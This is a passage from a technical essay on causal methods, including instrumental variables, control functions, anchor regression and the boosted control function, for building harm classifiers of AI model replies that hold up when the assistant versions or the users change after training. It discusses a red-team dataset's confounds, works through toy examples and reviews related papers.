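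Ganguli and colleagues trained the scorer on attacks against the largest prompted model, which is why that model received 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks, while each of the others received between 1,151 and 3,081. The rejection-sampling and reinforcement-learning models needed the scorer, so they must have been added later, and assignment can only have been random among the models available at the time. Collection ran from November 2021 to June 2022, but the released records don't include dates. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, who may have improved with practice. Each attack is linked to a worker, so an analyst can compare a worker's attacks on different models, but can't separate the effect of changing models from the effect of the worker's growing experience.

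Ganguli and colleagues accounted for differences in workers' ability as well as for plans and platform, and the main findings still held. This eases the concern that the findings depend on who attacked which model, but none of these controls accounts for time.

Attackers might also have recognised some models. The rejection-sampling models tended to avoid harm by being evasive, which a regular attacker could learn to spot. An attacker who thought a model was difficult might count a small slip as a success, and the model would then affect the rating directly. We can't tell from the data how often this happened.

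Comparing the plain and prompted models best avoids the timing problem, since neither needed the scorer. But their replies got similar harmlessness scores, so the first stage is probably weak. The large differences in harmlessness involve the later models. It may be better to compare the three sizes of the reinforcement-learning model, which received 7,871 attacks in total. The larger ones were harder to attack, and all three were probably in use at around the same time. But larger models also write more fluently, so X would have to measure more than harmfulness.

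The released harmlessness score is a poor choice for X, because Ganguli and colleagues used the same scorer to build the later models. Some of those models' replies will have good scores only because the scorer made a mistake. Among replies with equal scores, the ones from the later models may be more harmful, and which model wrote the reply would still predict the attacker's rating after accounting for X. An analyst should measure the text with a separate model.

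Assignment is a plausible instrument for models that ran side by side, if the text measure is independent and attackers couldn't recognise the models. It is not a plausible instrument for all twelve models pooled together. Using the outside reviewers' ratings would not fix this, because the 1,000 attacks they cover are split between the largest prompted model and the largest reinforcement-learning model, which ran at different times. A reviewer who sees only the transcript also has no side channel, so there is little confounding for a control function to remove.

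## Which deployment shifts the correction survives

Even with a perfect instrument, a developer has to decide how to use the estimated residual, and the best choice depends on what changes after training. The worked example with severity grades makes the options easy to compare because every prediction error has a simple formula. In that example, X = Z + V and Y = X + V + e, where Z is the version's default detail, V is the user's push, and Z, V and e are independent standard normal variables.

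### Three predictors and four shifts

The uncorrected predictor is 1.5X and the structural predictor is X. A third predictor, X + V, adds the residual, so the platform must still record Z at deployment. Subtracting each prediction from Y gives its error:

- Uncorrected: 0.5V − 0.5Z + e
- Structural: V + e
- Structural plus residual: e

With no shift, the mean squared errors are 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5 for the first, 1 + 1 = 2 for the second, and 1 for the third. The table adds three shifts and an event that could cause each one.

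| Change since training | Possible event | Uncorrected | Structural | Structural plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of Z rises to 3 | The platform launches much terser and much more thorough versions | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean of V rises by 2 | A forum post sends in malicious users who press hard for detail | 2.5 | 6 | 1 |
| Effect of V on the grade goes from +1 to −1 | Most persistent users are now vetted security researchers, and labellers are lenient with them | 3.5 | 2 | 5 |

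In the second row, the average of Z² rises from 1 to 9, so the uncorrected error becomes 0.25 + 0.25 × 9 + 1 = 3.5. The other two errors don't contain Z, so they stay the same. If Z has variance s², the uncorrected error is 1.25 + 0.25s², which exceeds the structural predictor's error of 2 when the standard deviation of Z passes √3, or about 1.73. A platform that expects smaller changes to its versions would do better without the correction, unless it can also use the residual.

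In the third row, the average of V² rises from 1 to 1 + 2² = 5. The uncorrected error is 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5, and the structural error is 5 + 1 = 6. Of that 6, 4 comes from grades being 2 points higher than predicted on average. A small sample of fresh labels would be enough to estimate that gap and add it back, which would return the errors to 1.5 and 2.

In the fourth row, Y = X − V + e. The three predictors' errors are −1.5V − 0.5Z + e, −V + e and −2V + e, so their mean squared errors are 2.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.5, 1 + 1 = 2 and 4 + 1 = 5. The structural predictor has the smallest error whenever the effect of V falls below half its original size. At exactly half, all three have a mean squared error of 1.25. If the platform stops showing labellers the account history, for example, the effect falls to zero and the mean squared errors are 1.5, 1 and 2. X and Z look the same as before, so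 the developer can't detect this kind of change without fresh labels.

As with yes-or-no labels, the third predictor also goes wrong if a model update changes the first stage. If an update adds two units of detail to every version's replies, the three predictors' errors are 2.5, 2 and 5. With the influx of persistent users in the third row, they were 2.5, 6 and 1. The second predictor is therefore the most accurate after the update and the third after the influx, even though X and Z look the same in both cases.

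If a new model stops giving in to pressure, X no longer depends on V, and the structural predictor becomes the best possible predictor from X alone, with an error of 2. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for shifts in X or Z. The structural function has the smallest worst-case error over a set of such shifts if at least one of them breaks the link between the input and the hidden factor. The framework excludes changes in the hidden factor itself or in how it affects the label, so it doesn't cover the last two rows of the table.

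### Anchor regression as a compromise

A developer who expects moderate changes in the versions can choose a slope between 1 and 1.5. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) provides a way to choose it. For any slope b, the method splits the prediction error into the part that a recorded variable, the *anchor*, explains and the part it doesn't. It multiplies the mean square of the explained part by a penalty g, adds the mean square of the unexplained part, and picks the b with the smallest total.

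With Z as the anchor, the error is

Y − bX = (1 − b)Z + (2 − b)V + e

so the method minimises

(2 − b)² + 1 + g(1 − b)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = (2 + g)/(1 + g). A penalty of 0 gives a slope of 2, the same slope a regression within a single version would give. A penalty of 1 gives the uncorrected slope of 1.5. As the penalty grows, the slope approaches 1.

The penalised loss equals the mean squared error when Z has a variance of g, so choosing the penalty means choosing how much variation in the versions to prepare for. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in linear models, this loss also equals the worst-case error over all shifts up to a size that g determines.

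At g = 9, the slope is 1.1. If the standard deviation of Z rises to 3, the error is 0.01 × 9 + 0.81 + 1 = 1.90, compared with 2 for the structural predictor and 3.5 for the uncorrected one. With no shift, the error is 1.82, which is still higher than the uncorrected predictor's. This slope has a lower error than both other predictors when the standard deviation of Z is between about 1.5 and 4.4. Above that range, the structural predictor is better. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor designed for one set of shifts may do worse than the structural function if the real shifts fall outside that set.

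Anchor regression can also work with an anchor that would be a bad instrument. Suppose labellers can see which version wrote a reply and are harsher on the detailed ones, so that Y = X + V + 0.5Z + e. With a very large penalty, the slope is 1.5, which overstates the effect of detail. But its prediction error is 0.5V + e, which has a mean square of 1.25 however much the versions vary. The true slope of 1 would have a mean squared error of 2.25 in the log, and 4.25 if the standard deviation of Z rose to 3. The slope of 1.5 predicts better because it includes the labellers' reaction to the version, so it works only while they can still see the version.

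Country and calendar time, which are poor instruments, could therefore be reasonable anchors. The protection covers only shifts that resemble the differences between countries or months already in the log, although the shifts can be larger than those differences.

### When the hidden factor itself shifts

With a slope of 1, the prediction error is V + e, so changes in the versions don't affect it. With a slope of 2, it is −Z + e, so changes in the users don't affect it. No single slope on X protects against both kinds of change, and here, making the classifier more robust to new assistant versions has made it more fragile to new users. When the mean of V rises by 2, the error stays at 2 with the slope of 2, but it rises to 6 with the structural slope of 1 and to about 5.1 with the anchor slope of 1.1.

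Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the same weakness when they simulated a shift in a hidden variable. Whatever the size of the shift, predicting with the true causal coefficient gave a larger error than ordinary regression, regression within levels of the anchor, or anchor regression with a penalty of 5.

Results on real data had also raised doubts about causal predictors. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and voting. For each task, they selected the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these included education and former smoking, but not high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause. They trained models on one group of people and tested them on both that group and a new one. In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature were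 more accurate on both groups than models with only the causal features. Adding features that the outcome causes also helped.

Nastl and Hardt considered this consistent with the theory. They concluded that its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs, and that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets on which those methods succeed. But they tested feature selection. They fitted the outcome directly to the causal features, without an instrument, so any hidden confounding remained. In the running example, a model with only the causal feature X would learn 1.5X, the uncorrected predictor. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well a control function would have done.

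Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. Many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relation to the outcome, which suggests that they were wrongly labelled as causal or that there were unmeasured confounders. Many of the other features were stable, so including them helped. Machlanski and colleagues then ran a simulation in which they reversed the sign of the non-causal features' relation to the outcome, much as in the last row of the table, and the causal predictor performed better than the one that also used non-causal features.

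### Learning each environment separately

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounding for the benchmark results. They argue that when a hidden confounder's distribution differs between environments, such as countries or periods, a model has to learn relations specific to each environment as well as those common to all. Their main theorem is about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If Ŷ is the prediction and E is the environment, the theorem states that

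I(Y; Ŷ) = I(X; Y | E) − I(X; Y | Ŷ)

The left side measures how much the prediction reveals about the label. The first term on the right measures how much the text reveals about the label within each environment, and the second measures the information in the text that the prediction doesn't use. The theorem applies when a hidden confounder affects both the text and the label, and one of them causes the other. If it holds, a model should learn as much as possible within each environment, and it gains nothing further from being invariant.

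But the equality isn't exact in general. The invented log of weapon questions and its deployment period fit the theorem's causal graph, and we can treat them as two environments of equal size. Whether a message asks about a weapon gives 0.196 bits of information about its label in the pooled data, but an average of 0.178 bits within each environment. If a predictor used all of this information, the last term would be zero, and under the theorem the two numbers would be equal. The proof assumes that knowing the label doesn't reduce the information the text carries about the environment. Here it reduces that information from 0.024 bits to 0.006, so the assumption fails. The advice may still be good, but its support has to come from the experiments, not the theorem.

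Those experiments used eight public datasets with natural shifts. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees and pools the environments, classified 77.0% of cases correctly in new environments, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary neural network. Accuracy was 64.9% for invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a relation that is optimal in every environment at once. These figures are averages over five random settings for each method. Invariant risk minimisation was also far behind on data like the training set, with 71.2% against 85.2% for XGBoost, so much of its deficit may come from poor fitting rather than the shift.

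Reddy and colleagues also estimated how much the relation between features and outcome changed across environments, and took the changes as a sign of hidden confounding. Their estimates were about 2.1 for both diabetes and receipt of food stamps. This quantity can't exceed one bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so the estimates must be wrong and aren't good evidence of how common hidden confounding is.

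The simulation is more persuasive. Y rose with X in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope because the hidden factor's average differed between environments. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean of X, corrected the sign.

The same idea works in the running example if users change while the versions stay the same. A developer could add half the current average of X to the uncorrected prediction. When the mean of V rises by 2, so does the average of X, and the extra term brings the error back from 2.5 to 1.5 without new labels. But if the average rises because the versions have become more detailed, the extra term raises the error from 2.5 to 5.5.

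A second paper from the same group tries to explain why boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, does well on such data. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, argue that it implicitly sorts cases into stable environments and learns to predict within them. A predictor is "sufficient" in their sense if, once we have its prediction, knowing the environment adds little information about the outcome. (This has no connection with the boosted control function of Gnecco and colleagues, which adds to f0 whatever the parts of X that the instrument doesn't move can predict about the hidden confounder.)

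Abbavaram and colleagues prove that boosting gets close to sufficiency in a finite number of rounds, provided that each new tree adds at least a minimum amount of information about the outcome. New trees can't keep doing so once earlier ones have used everything in X. In the running example, a detailed reply from a thorough version looks the same as one that a persistent user extracted from a terse version, so boosting on X alone would converge on 1.5X however many rounds it ran. Boosting can find hidden groups of users only if the recorded features contain information about them.

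### Proxies in a safety log

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that the hidden factor influences. For a user's persistence or intent, a safety log could offer:

- how often the user rephrased a request after a refusal
- earlier warnings or confirmed violations on the account
- the age of the account and the site that referred the user
- a purpose that the user stated before starting, as in some red-team exercises

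Suppose the log contains a proxy S, equal to V plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A regression of Y on X and S gives the prediction X + (X + S)/3. Its errors for the four rows of the table are 1.33, 2.22, 1.78 and 4.00. It beats the uncorrected predictor in the first three rows without using Z, and its error is far lower than the structural predictor's when there is an influx of persistent users. Halving the noise's standard deviation changes the errors to 1.17, 1.39, 1.28 and 4.50. The better proxy lowers the error in the first three rows but raises it under a reversal, because the prediction then depends more on V.

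Reddy and colleagues report the same benefit in simulations, where adding proxies for the hidden confounder steadily lowered the prediction error. They also warn that learning separate relations for each environment can exploit sensitive information. If each country is an environment, for example, identical messages may get different scores in different countries. A proxy, like V itself, can also help the classifier reproduce labelling error.

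The platform may not have the proxy, or want to use it, when the classifier scores a message. Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, need it only for training. They assume that the hidden factor divides cases into a limited number of types. Their method has three steps:

1. Use the relation between text and proxy to estimate how likely each type is for a given text.
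2. Train a separate predictor, or "expert", for each type.
3. At deployment, estimate the new share of each type from unlabelled texts, and reweight the experts to match.

The weapon example illustrates the last step. Suppose we know from the first two steps the harm rates within each group, and that hostile senders ask about weapons in 80% of their messages and other senders in 20%. When weapon questions rise to 50% of all messages, the share q of messages from hostile senders must satisfy 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5, so q is 50%. Reweighting then gives harm rates of 65% for weapon questions and 15% for other messages, which match the deployment rates exactly.

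The first step requires a proxy that is unrelated to the wording of the message among senders of the same type, so a score computed from the same text doesn't qualify. The proxy also needs at least as many values as there are types, and its distribution has to distinguish them. Deployment must not bring in a type that was absent from the log. Each type must also have some texts that more likely than not come from it. The invented log just misses this last condition, because hostile senders write exactly half of the weapon questions and a smaller share of everything else.

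Prashant and colleagues argue that texts with many informative features will usually meet this condition. I expect that is true of careless users, but a skilled attacker has good reason to write like a curious student and can open a new account to shed an incriminating history.

A developer without an instrument or a proxy can still assess how inaccurate the predictions might be. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) bound the error that remains after reweighting the log to match new texts. The bound depends on how much of the unexplained variation in the outcome the missing variable accounts for, how much it would change the weights, and how strongly these two effects are correlated.

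In the weapon example, reweighting predicts an average harm rate of 29%. The sender's type accounts for 23% of the remaining variation in labels and would raise the mean squared weight by 36%, and the two effects are perfectly correlated. The bound is therefore 11 percentage points either way, giving a range of 18% to 40%, with the true rate of 40% at the top. A developer wouldn't know how strong these effects are, so Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by comparison with variables in the data, or working backwards from the classifier's actual performance if some deployment labels are available.

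### Inputs outside the training range

The errors in the shift table also hold only if the straight line continues wherever the new replies fall. In a log of 10,000 conversations, the most detailed reply would typically be about 5.4 units above average. If the standard deviation of Z then rises to 3, about 8% of replies will be further than that from the average, in either direction. Severity might reach the top of its scale beyond the logged range, so that further detail adds nothing. The structural error would then no longer be 2, and this could not be detected from the log.

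Christiansen and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem without restricting the possible functions. Suppose f0 could be any continuous function and deployment brings inputs from a region that training never covered. Then for any predictor, some model matches the training distribution exactly but makes the predictor's worst-case error exceed the best achievable by an arbitrarily large amount. This is true even if the instrument has identified f0 perfectly within the training range.

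Restricting f0 can help. Christiansen and colleagues' method, NILE, assumes that f0 continues in a straight line beyond the training range. A weaker assumption is that f0 has a maximum slope. Suppose it can't change by more than 2 points per unit of detail, and the shifts to guard against include one that breaks the link between X and V. Under their bound, the worst-case error can then exceed the best achievable by up to 1.3 if new replies are at most 0.1 units outside the range, and by up to 9.7 if they are at most 0.5 units outside. The structural error within the range is only 2, so this assumption gives useful protection only very close to the training data.

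New values of the instrument raise a similar problem. If a new version's default is far above any that the platform has tried, the developer can't predict how much it will change replies without assuming a particular shape for the first stage. Christiansen and colleagues show that any predictor other than f0 can then do arbitrarily badly, even when f0 is known to be a straight line. The same problem limits anchor regression, whose guarantee assumes that the anchor's effect stays linear.

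With a single measure of detail, a developer can check whether a new reply falls within the range of the logged replies. This check is harder with hundreds of text features, because a reply can be within the logged range on every feature and still combine them in a way that no logged reply did.

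## Text with many features and few instruments

The worked examples have described each reply with one number, such as its level of detail. A text classifier usually works from an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. For example, *Enhancing CTR Prediction in Recommendation Domain with Search Query Representation* (2024) describes *IV4Rec+*, a recommender system that uses 768-number embeddings from the language model BERT. An experiment with a few assistant versions can move such an embedding in only a few directions, so we can't use the log to estimate how the text's other features affect the label.

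### The rank problem

Suppose a platform randomly assigns each conversation to one of four assistant versions. Each version's average embedding is a point in 768-dimensional space, and the differences among four points span at most three dimensions. If the versions differ mainly in reply length, the four points may lie almost on a line.

In the model X = M0 Z + V, Z can record the version with three yes-or-no variables, so M0 is a matrix with 768 rows and three columns. Its rank, the number of independent directions in which Z moves the average text, is at most three. In the other 765 directions, all the variation comes from V.

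Let R be a matrix whose columns are those 765 directions, and let R'X be the embedding's coordinates along them. Since Z doesn't contribute to these coordinates,

R'X = R'V

An analyst can add any function of R'X to f0, subtract the same function of R'V from the control function, and get exactly the same fit. This leaves a function of 765 variables undetermined, and a larger log doesn't determine it. With one feature and a good instrument, only a constant was undetermined, and a simple convention fixed it.

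Gnecco and colleagues have an example with two features that shows this on a small scale. With a noise term e added to the label, it is

X1 = Z + V1

X2 = Z + V2

Y = X1 + V1 + e

where Z, V1, V2 and e are independent standard normal variables. X1 could be a reply's level of detail and X2 its length, both of which rise with the version's default. V1 is the user's push for detail, which labellers can see, and V2 is whatever else makes a reply longer. The structural function is f0(x) = x1 and the control function is v1.

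Z moves both features by the same amount, so their difference is the part it doesn't move: X1 − X2 = V1 − V2. We can therefore write the same grade in another way:

X1 + V1 = (2X1 − X2) + V2

Two descriptions of the grades fit every conversation in the log equally well. In the first, length has no effect on the grade, while in the second, each unit of length lowers the grade by one point and detail counts twice as much as in the first. A developer therefore can't tell from these data whether labellers penalise length.

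### The boosted control function

Gnecco and colleagues give up on recovering f0 and look for a predictor that the log does determine. Writing c(V) for the control function E[U | V], they define the boosted control function as

B(x) = f0(x) + E[c(V) | R'X = R'x]

The second term is the best prediction of the control function from the part of the text that the instrument Z doesn't move. If Z moves the text in every direction, there is no such part, and B is f0. If Z moves nothing, R'X is the whole text, and B is the ordinary least-squares predictor E[Y | X]. With four versions and 768 features, B lies between these two cases. The second term uses information about the hidden factor, but only from the part of the text that changing Z can't affect.

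In the example, V1 and V2 have equal variances, so V1 accounts for half of any difference between them on average, and V2 for minus half. The two descriptions of the grade then give

x1 + (x1 − x2)/2 = 1.5x1 − 0.5x2

(2x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2)/2 = 1.5x1 − 0.5x2

The same cancellation happens in general. If an analyst wrongly moves any function of R'x from the control function into f0, the last term adds it back with the opposite sign. So B is identified if the data leave only a function of R'x undetermined.

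Gnecco and colleagues prove that this holds under either of two sets of conditions. If Z is continuous, f0 and the control function must be differentiable, and Z and V must vary over regions without gaps. If Z takes only a few values, as with four versions, f0 can have any shape, but the control function must be linear in V. The pairs of versions that produce overlapping texts must also together cover every direction in which Z moves.

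Because of the overlap, the same reply could have come from a terse version or a thorough one. f0 is the same in both cases because it depends only on the text, so any difference in the average grade must come from the difference in V, which is known from the first stage. Comparing the average grades therefore gives the slope of the control function along the direction that separates the two versions.

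### Five steps from log to predictor

The estimation procedure extends the usual two steps:

1. Regress X on Z to estimate M0 and its rank.
2. Subtract the fitted values from X to get the residuals V.
3. Find R, the directions at right angles to everything that M0 moves.
4. Fit the label as f(X) + c(V), the sum of a function of the text and a function of the residual.
5. Regress the fitted values of c(V) on R'X, and add the resulting function to f.

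At deployment, the classifier needs only the text, not the version or an up-to-date first stage.

The fourth step is the hardest for a flexible model. Once we know the text, the residual tells us only how far the version had moved it, which is one of four known shifts. Everything else in V is already in X, and a model could assign a pattern in those shared directions to either function. That does no harm if the fifth step is accurate, but it leaves a lot for the fifth step to undo. Gnecco and colleagues estimate the functions with an algorithm they call *ControlTwicing*, which can use any flexible regression method. It builds up f and c by fitting what the current estimates leave unexplained. (The name refers to "twicing", John Tukey's term for fitting a curve a second time to the residuals of a first fit.)

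### Compared with least squares

In the two-feature example, least squares gives the prediction (5x1 − x2)/3. Subtracting each prediction from the grade gives its error:

- Least squares: (V1 + V2 − Z)/3 + e
- Boosted control function: (V1 + V2)/2 + e
- Structural function: V1 + e

If Z has a standard deviation of s, the mean squared error of least squares is 1 + (2 + s²)/9. The error of the boosted control function is always 1.5. The two are equal when s² = 2.5, so the boosted control function is better when s exceeds about 1.58. The table also includes the structural function, although no developer could estimate it from this log.

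| Change since training | Least squares | Boosted control function | Structural function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of Z rises to 3 | 2.22 | 1.5 | 2 |
| A new version adds 2 to detail but nothing to length | 3.11 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the first two rows, the boosted control function is better than the structural function, because the difference between detail and length reveals something about the user. In the last row, a new version changes that difference. The classifier interprets the extra detail as evidence of a persistent user and predicts a grade that is one point too high on average. So the protection covers new versions that go further in the directions the experiment already explored, but not versions that change the text in a new way. (Changes in the users themselves aren't covered either, as before.)

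Hundreds of features can make the correction either unnecessary or no better than f0. Suppose there are 768 features, each equal to Z plus its own independent V, and the label is still X1 + V1 + e. Averaging the features gives Z almost exactly, so least squares can work out V1 without the log, and its error stays close to 1 when the versions become more varied. Now suppose instead that one hidden push raises all 768 features equally, as Z does. The parts of the text that Z doesn't move contain no trace of the push, so the boosted control function is the same as f0. The mean squared errors are then roughly those of the one-feature example, with 2 for f0 and, for least squares, 1.5 before the shift and 3.5 after it.

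I expect a safety log to be closer to the second case where it matters most. A persistent user and a thorough version both make a reply more detailed, so their effects on the embedding probably point in similar directions.

### The worst-case guarantee

Gnecco and colleagues use a strong definition of invariance, which requires the whole distribution of a predictor's errors to stay the same under every shift in a given class. The boosted control function satisfies it because its error depends only on U and V. A weaker requirement, that the average error be zero for every version, isn't enough when f0 can be curved. In the two-feature example, x1(x1 − x2) − 1 averages zero at every value of Z, so adding it to the boosted control function wouldn't violate the weaker requirement. But it would add 3 + 2Z² to the error variance, so predictions would get steadily worse as versions became more extreme.

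*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) describes a similar failure of a different criterion, which requires a predictor's mean squared error to be the same at every value of its prediction. Under hidden confounding, a predictor that exploits the confounded inputs can meet this criterion with a lower error than the causal predictor, so a search for the most accurate invariant predictor may return the first predictor instead.

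The main theorem of Gnecco and colleagues is that no predictor based on the text has a smaller worst-case mean squared error than B:

sup E[(Y − B(X))²] = inf sup E[(Y − f(X))²]

Here "sup" is the worst case over all the shifts, and "inf" is the best result that any predictor f could achieve. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The two equations of the model are correct, with Z moving the text by M0 Z.
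- Z is independent of U and V, whose joint distribution doesn't change.
- The class of possible shifts includes normal distributions of Z with arbitrarily large variance.
- Either U and V are jointly normal, or V has a density and the control function is bounded.

The argument compares the boosted control function, B, with a least-squares predictor refitted on labels from the new distribution, which B does not have. As the versions become more varied, the parts of the text that Z changes become less informative about V. In the limit, only R'X is informative, and the refitted predictor does no better than B. In the two-feature example, B's error is always 1.5, while the refitted predictor's error is 1.33 when Z has a standard deviation of 1, 1.47 when it is 3 and almost 1.5 when it is 10. No predictor can therefore guarantee an error below 1.5 regardless of how much Z varies.

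When nothing shifts, the guarantee has a price, which Gnecco and colleagues express exactly:

E[(E[c(V) | X] − E[c(V) | R'X])²]

This is the average squared difference between two predictions of the control function, one from the whole text and one from only the part that Z doesn't affect. In the example it is 1/6, the difference between 1.5 and 1.33.

The assumption about arbitrarily large shifts matters for a platform with a few versions. Suppose there were only two, with Z at −1 and 1, each handling half the traffic in training. Z² would always be 1, so however the platform later divided the traffic between them, the error would stay at 1.33 for least squares and 1.5 for the boosted control function. In this example, the boosted control function is worth using only if the platform expects to launch versions well outside the range it has tested. The first stage would also have to hold for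 those new versions, which the platform can't confirm from a log of old ones.

### Some direct effects are harmless for prediction

If labellers can see which version wrote a reply and are harsher on some versions, the instrument has a direct effect on the label. The method can absorb this effect if the effect is linear in M0 Z, which is how much the version changes the text.

Suppose labellers add half a point for each unit of the default, so that in the two-feature example

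Y = X1 + V1 + 0.5Z + e

Since Z = X1 − V1, this is the same as

Y = 1.5X1 + 0.5V1 + e

The equation again has the required form, a function of the text plus a term independent of Z. Its boosted control function is 1.75x1 − 0.25x2. The error is (V1 + V2)/4 + e, which has a mean square of 1.125 no matter how much the versions vary. A version that writes more detailed replies also gets harsher treatment, and the classifier can predict that treatment from the text.

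The same formula would give a misleading description of how labellers respond to text. If someone edited a reply to add one unit each of detail and length, the grade would actually rise by one point, but the formula predicts a rise of 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.5. A team could therefore use the predictor to grade new replies, but shouldn't use it to decide whether asking the assistant for shorter answers would reduce harm.

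With four versions, any pattern of direct effects on the average grade is harmless in this sense, provided the average embeddings span all three possible directions. Direct effects become a problem when two versions produce similar text but labellers treat them differently. If one of them carries a warning banner that adds a point to every grade, moving traffic to that version raises the grades without changing the text, so no predictor that uses only the text could track the change.

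### Simulations and California house prices

Gnecco and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 10 features, five exogenous variables (the role Z plays here) and 1,000 observations, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The boosted control function generalised better than ordinary machine learning to shifts that were absent from the training data. They simulated the data from the model the method assumes, so the results are evidence that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not of how often they hold.

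Another simulation examined the first stage alone. Z moved the features in five directions, and the number of features and of exogenous variables was 10 or 15. Gnecco and colleagues varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000 and measured the distance between the estimated directions and the true ones. As the sample size grew, this distance shrank towards zero much faster when the movement due to Z was clear than when it was faint.

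Their test on real data used house prices in 20,640 small areas of California. They divided the state along the 35th parallel and the 120th meridian, then trained on some parts and predicted prices in the rest, using 12 different splits. For each split, they trained on a random 80% of the training region and tested on the remaining 20% and on all of the other region, repeating this 10 times. Both the boosted control function and the ordinary predictor used XGBoost.

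The boosted control function had a lower error in the new region on splits such as these three:

- trained on the north, tested on the south
- trained on the north and southwest, tested on the southeast
- trained on the southwest, tested on everywhere else

On the other splits, and on held-out areas from the training region, the two methods performed about equally well. Two of the three gains also come from almost the same test. The southwest part is little more than a stretch of coast around Santa Maria and Lompoc, so the first two splits both essentially train on northern California and predict prices around Los Angeles and San Diego. The reverse split, from south to north, showed no clear gain.

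XGBoost is at least a demanding comparison, since boosting often copes well with shifts like these, as Abbavaram and colleagues point out. But Gnecco and colleagues gave f a learning rate of 0.025, half that of the ordinary predictor, to keep it from overfitting. Slower learning might account for part of the gain, and a fair check would give the ordinary predictor the same rate. I think the housing results are mildly encouraging, because they show that the method can help under a real shift and that it did little harm where it didn't help. But predicting house prices from a handful of numerical features is very different from predicting moderation labels from an embedding.

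### How well the model fits text

In the equation X = M0 Z + V, a new version moves every reply's embedding by the same amount and direction. Real versions probably don't behave like this. An instruction to answer in numbered steps would change most replies about chemistry, but would barely change a refusal or a one-line greeting. This would change the average embedding, the spread around it and the relation between features. The residual V would then have a different distribution in each version, contrary to the model.

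A developer can check this without labels by comparing the residuals across versions. If their variances or correlations clearly differ, the guarantee doesn't apply. Gnecco and colleagues list non-additive effects of Z on the input or label as a question for future work.

The overlap condition is also easy to check. A developer can train a model to guess from the embedding which version wrote a reply. If the model is nearly always right, almost no replies could have come from more than one version, and the comparison that identifies the control function rests on little data. The more features an embedding has, the easier this guess becomes, because differences too small to notice in any one feature can together identify the version.

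More features also make it harder to estimate the directions in which Z moves the embedding. Suppose two versions have 1,000 replies each, the 768 features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the true difference between the average embeddings has a length of 0.5. The sampling errors across all the features have a combined length of about 1.24, so the estimated direction is typically about 68 degrees away from the true one. With 100,000 replies per version, the angle falls to about 14 degrees. A platform could reduce the noise by compressing the embedding to a few dozen features before the first stage, but if this discards features that labellers respond to, their effect becomes part of the unexplained label.

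When Z has a weak effect, a small difference in the first-stage estimate can also change the choice of rank and lead the platform to deploy a very different predictor. In the two-feature example, suppose the standard deviation of Z in the training log is only 0.1. If the developer concludes that Z moves the text in one direction, the method gives the boosted control function, with an error of 1.5. If the movement is too faint to detect, the developer will set the rank to zero, and the method gives least squares, with an error of 1.01. The least-squares error will grow to 9.65 if the standard deviation of Z later rises to 3.

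The theory covers squared error, which suits severity grades better than yes-or-no labels. If a classifier gives a reply a 0.2 probability of harm, its error is either −0.2 or 0.8. If the probability is 0.6, the error is either −0.6 or 0.4. Because the possible errors depend on the prediction, their distribution generally changes when new versions produce different texts, even if every probability is correct. A useful yes-or-no classifier therefore cannot achieve strong invariance, except perhaps approximately.

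The model also assumes that the label does not influence the text. This assumption would fail if X covered a whole conversation in which a live safety system flagged an early message, and the flag made the assistant more guarded and led the user to rephrase. Gnecco and colleagues consider this kind of feedback an open problem for nonlinear models. A developer can avoid it by using only the text that came before the label.

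For graded labels, a developer can finish by checking whether the predictor is invariant. Gnecco and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor's errors are independent of Z in the training data. Conversely, a predictor whose errors are independent of Z there is invariant to shifts that only change how often the logged values of Z occur. The developer can set aside part of the log, compute the errors there, and compare their averages and spread across the four versions. In the two-feature example, least squares would fail this check because its errors fall by a third of a point for each unit of Z. The check doesn't detect problems with versions that aren't in the log.

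### Residuals of embeddings in recommender systems

I know of no published safety classifier that adds a first-stage residual to a text embedding. The nearest precedents are recommender systems, which predict what a user will click on. Their click logs contain only the items the system showed, so they mix users' preferences with the effects of exposure and position on the page.

*A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) describes IV4Rec, a framework that uses people's search behaviour as an instrument. It splits an embedding into the part that searches predict and a residual. The predicted part is supposed to represent the user's own preference for an item, and the residual to represent associations created by how the system displays items. IV4Rec then recombines the two parts with different weights. According to *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning*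 (2022), the method is a two-stage regression with embedded searches as instruments. IV4Rec+, which uses 768-dimensional BERT embeddings, applies the method to both user and item embeddings.

*Mitigating Dual Latent Confounding Biases in Recommender Systems* (2024) introduces a later system, IViDR, that uses embeddings of user features as the instrument. It too splits the treatment into a fitted part and a residual, then recombines them and uses the result to reconstruct the interaction data. A neural network then infers the remaining hidden factors from the original data, the reconstructed data, and proxy variables.

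These systems show that engineers can compute first-stage residuals for long embeddings and build a working predictor from them. They keep the residual, so they are closer to a classifier that uses V than to one that uses only f0 or the boosted control function. They also need the searches or user features for every prediction.

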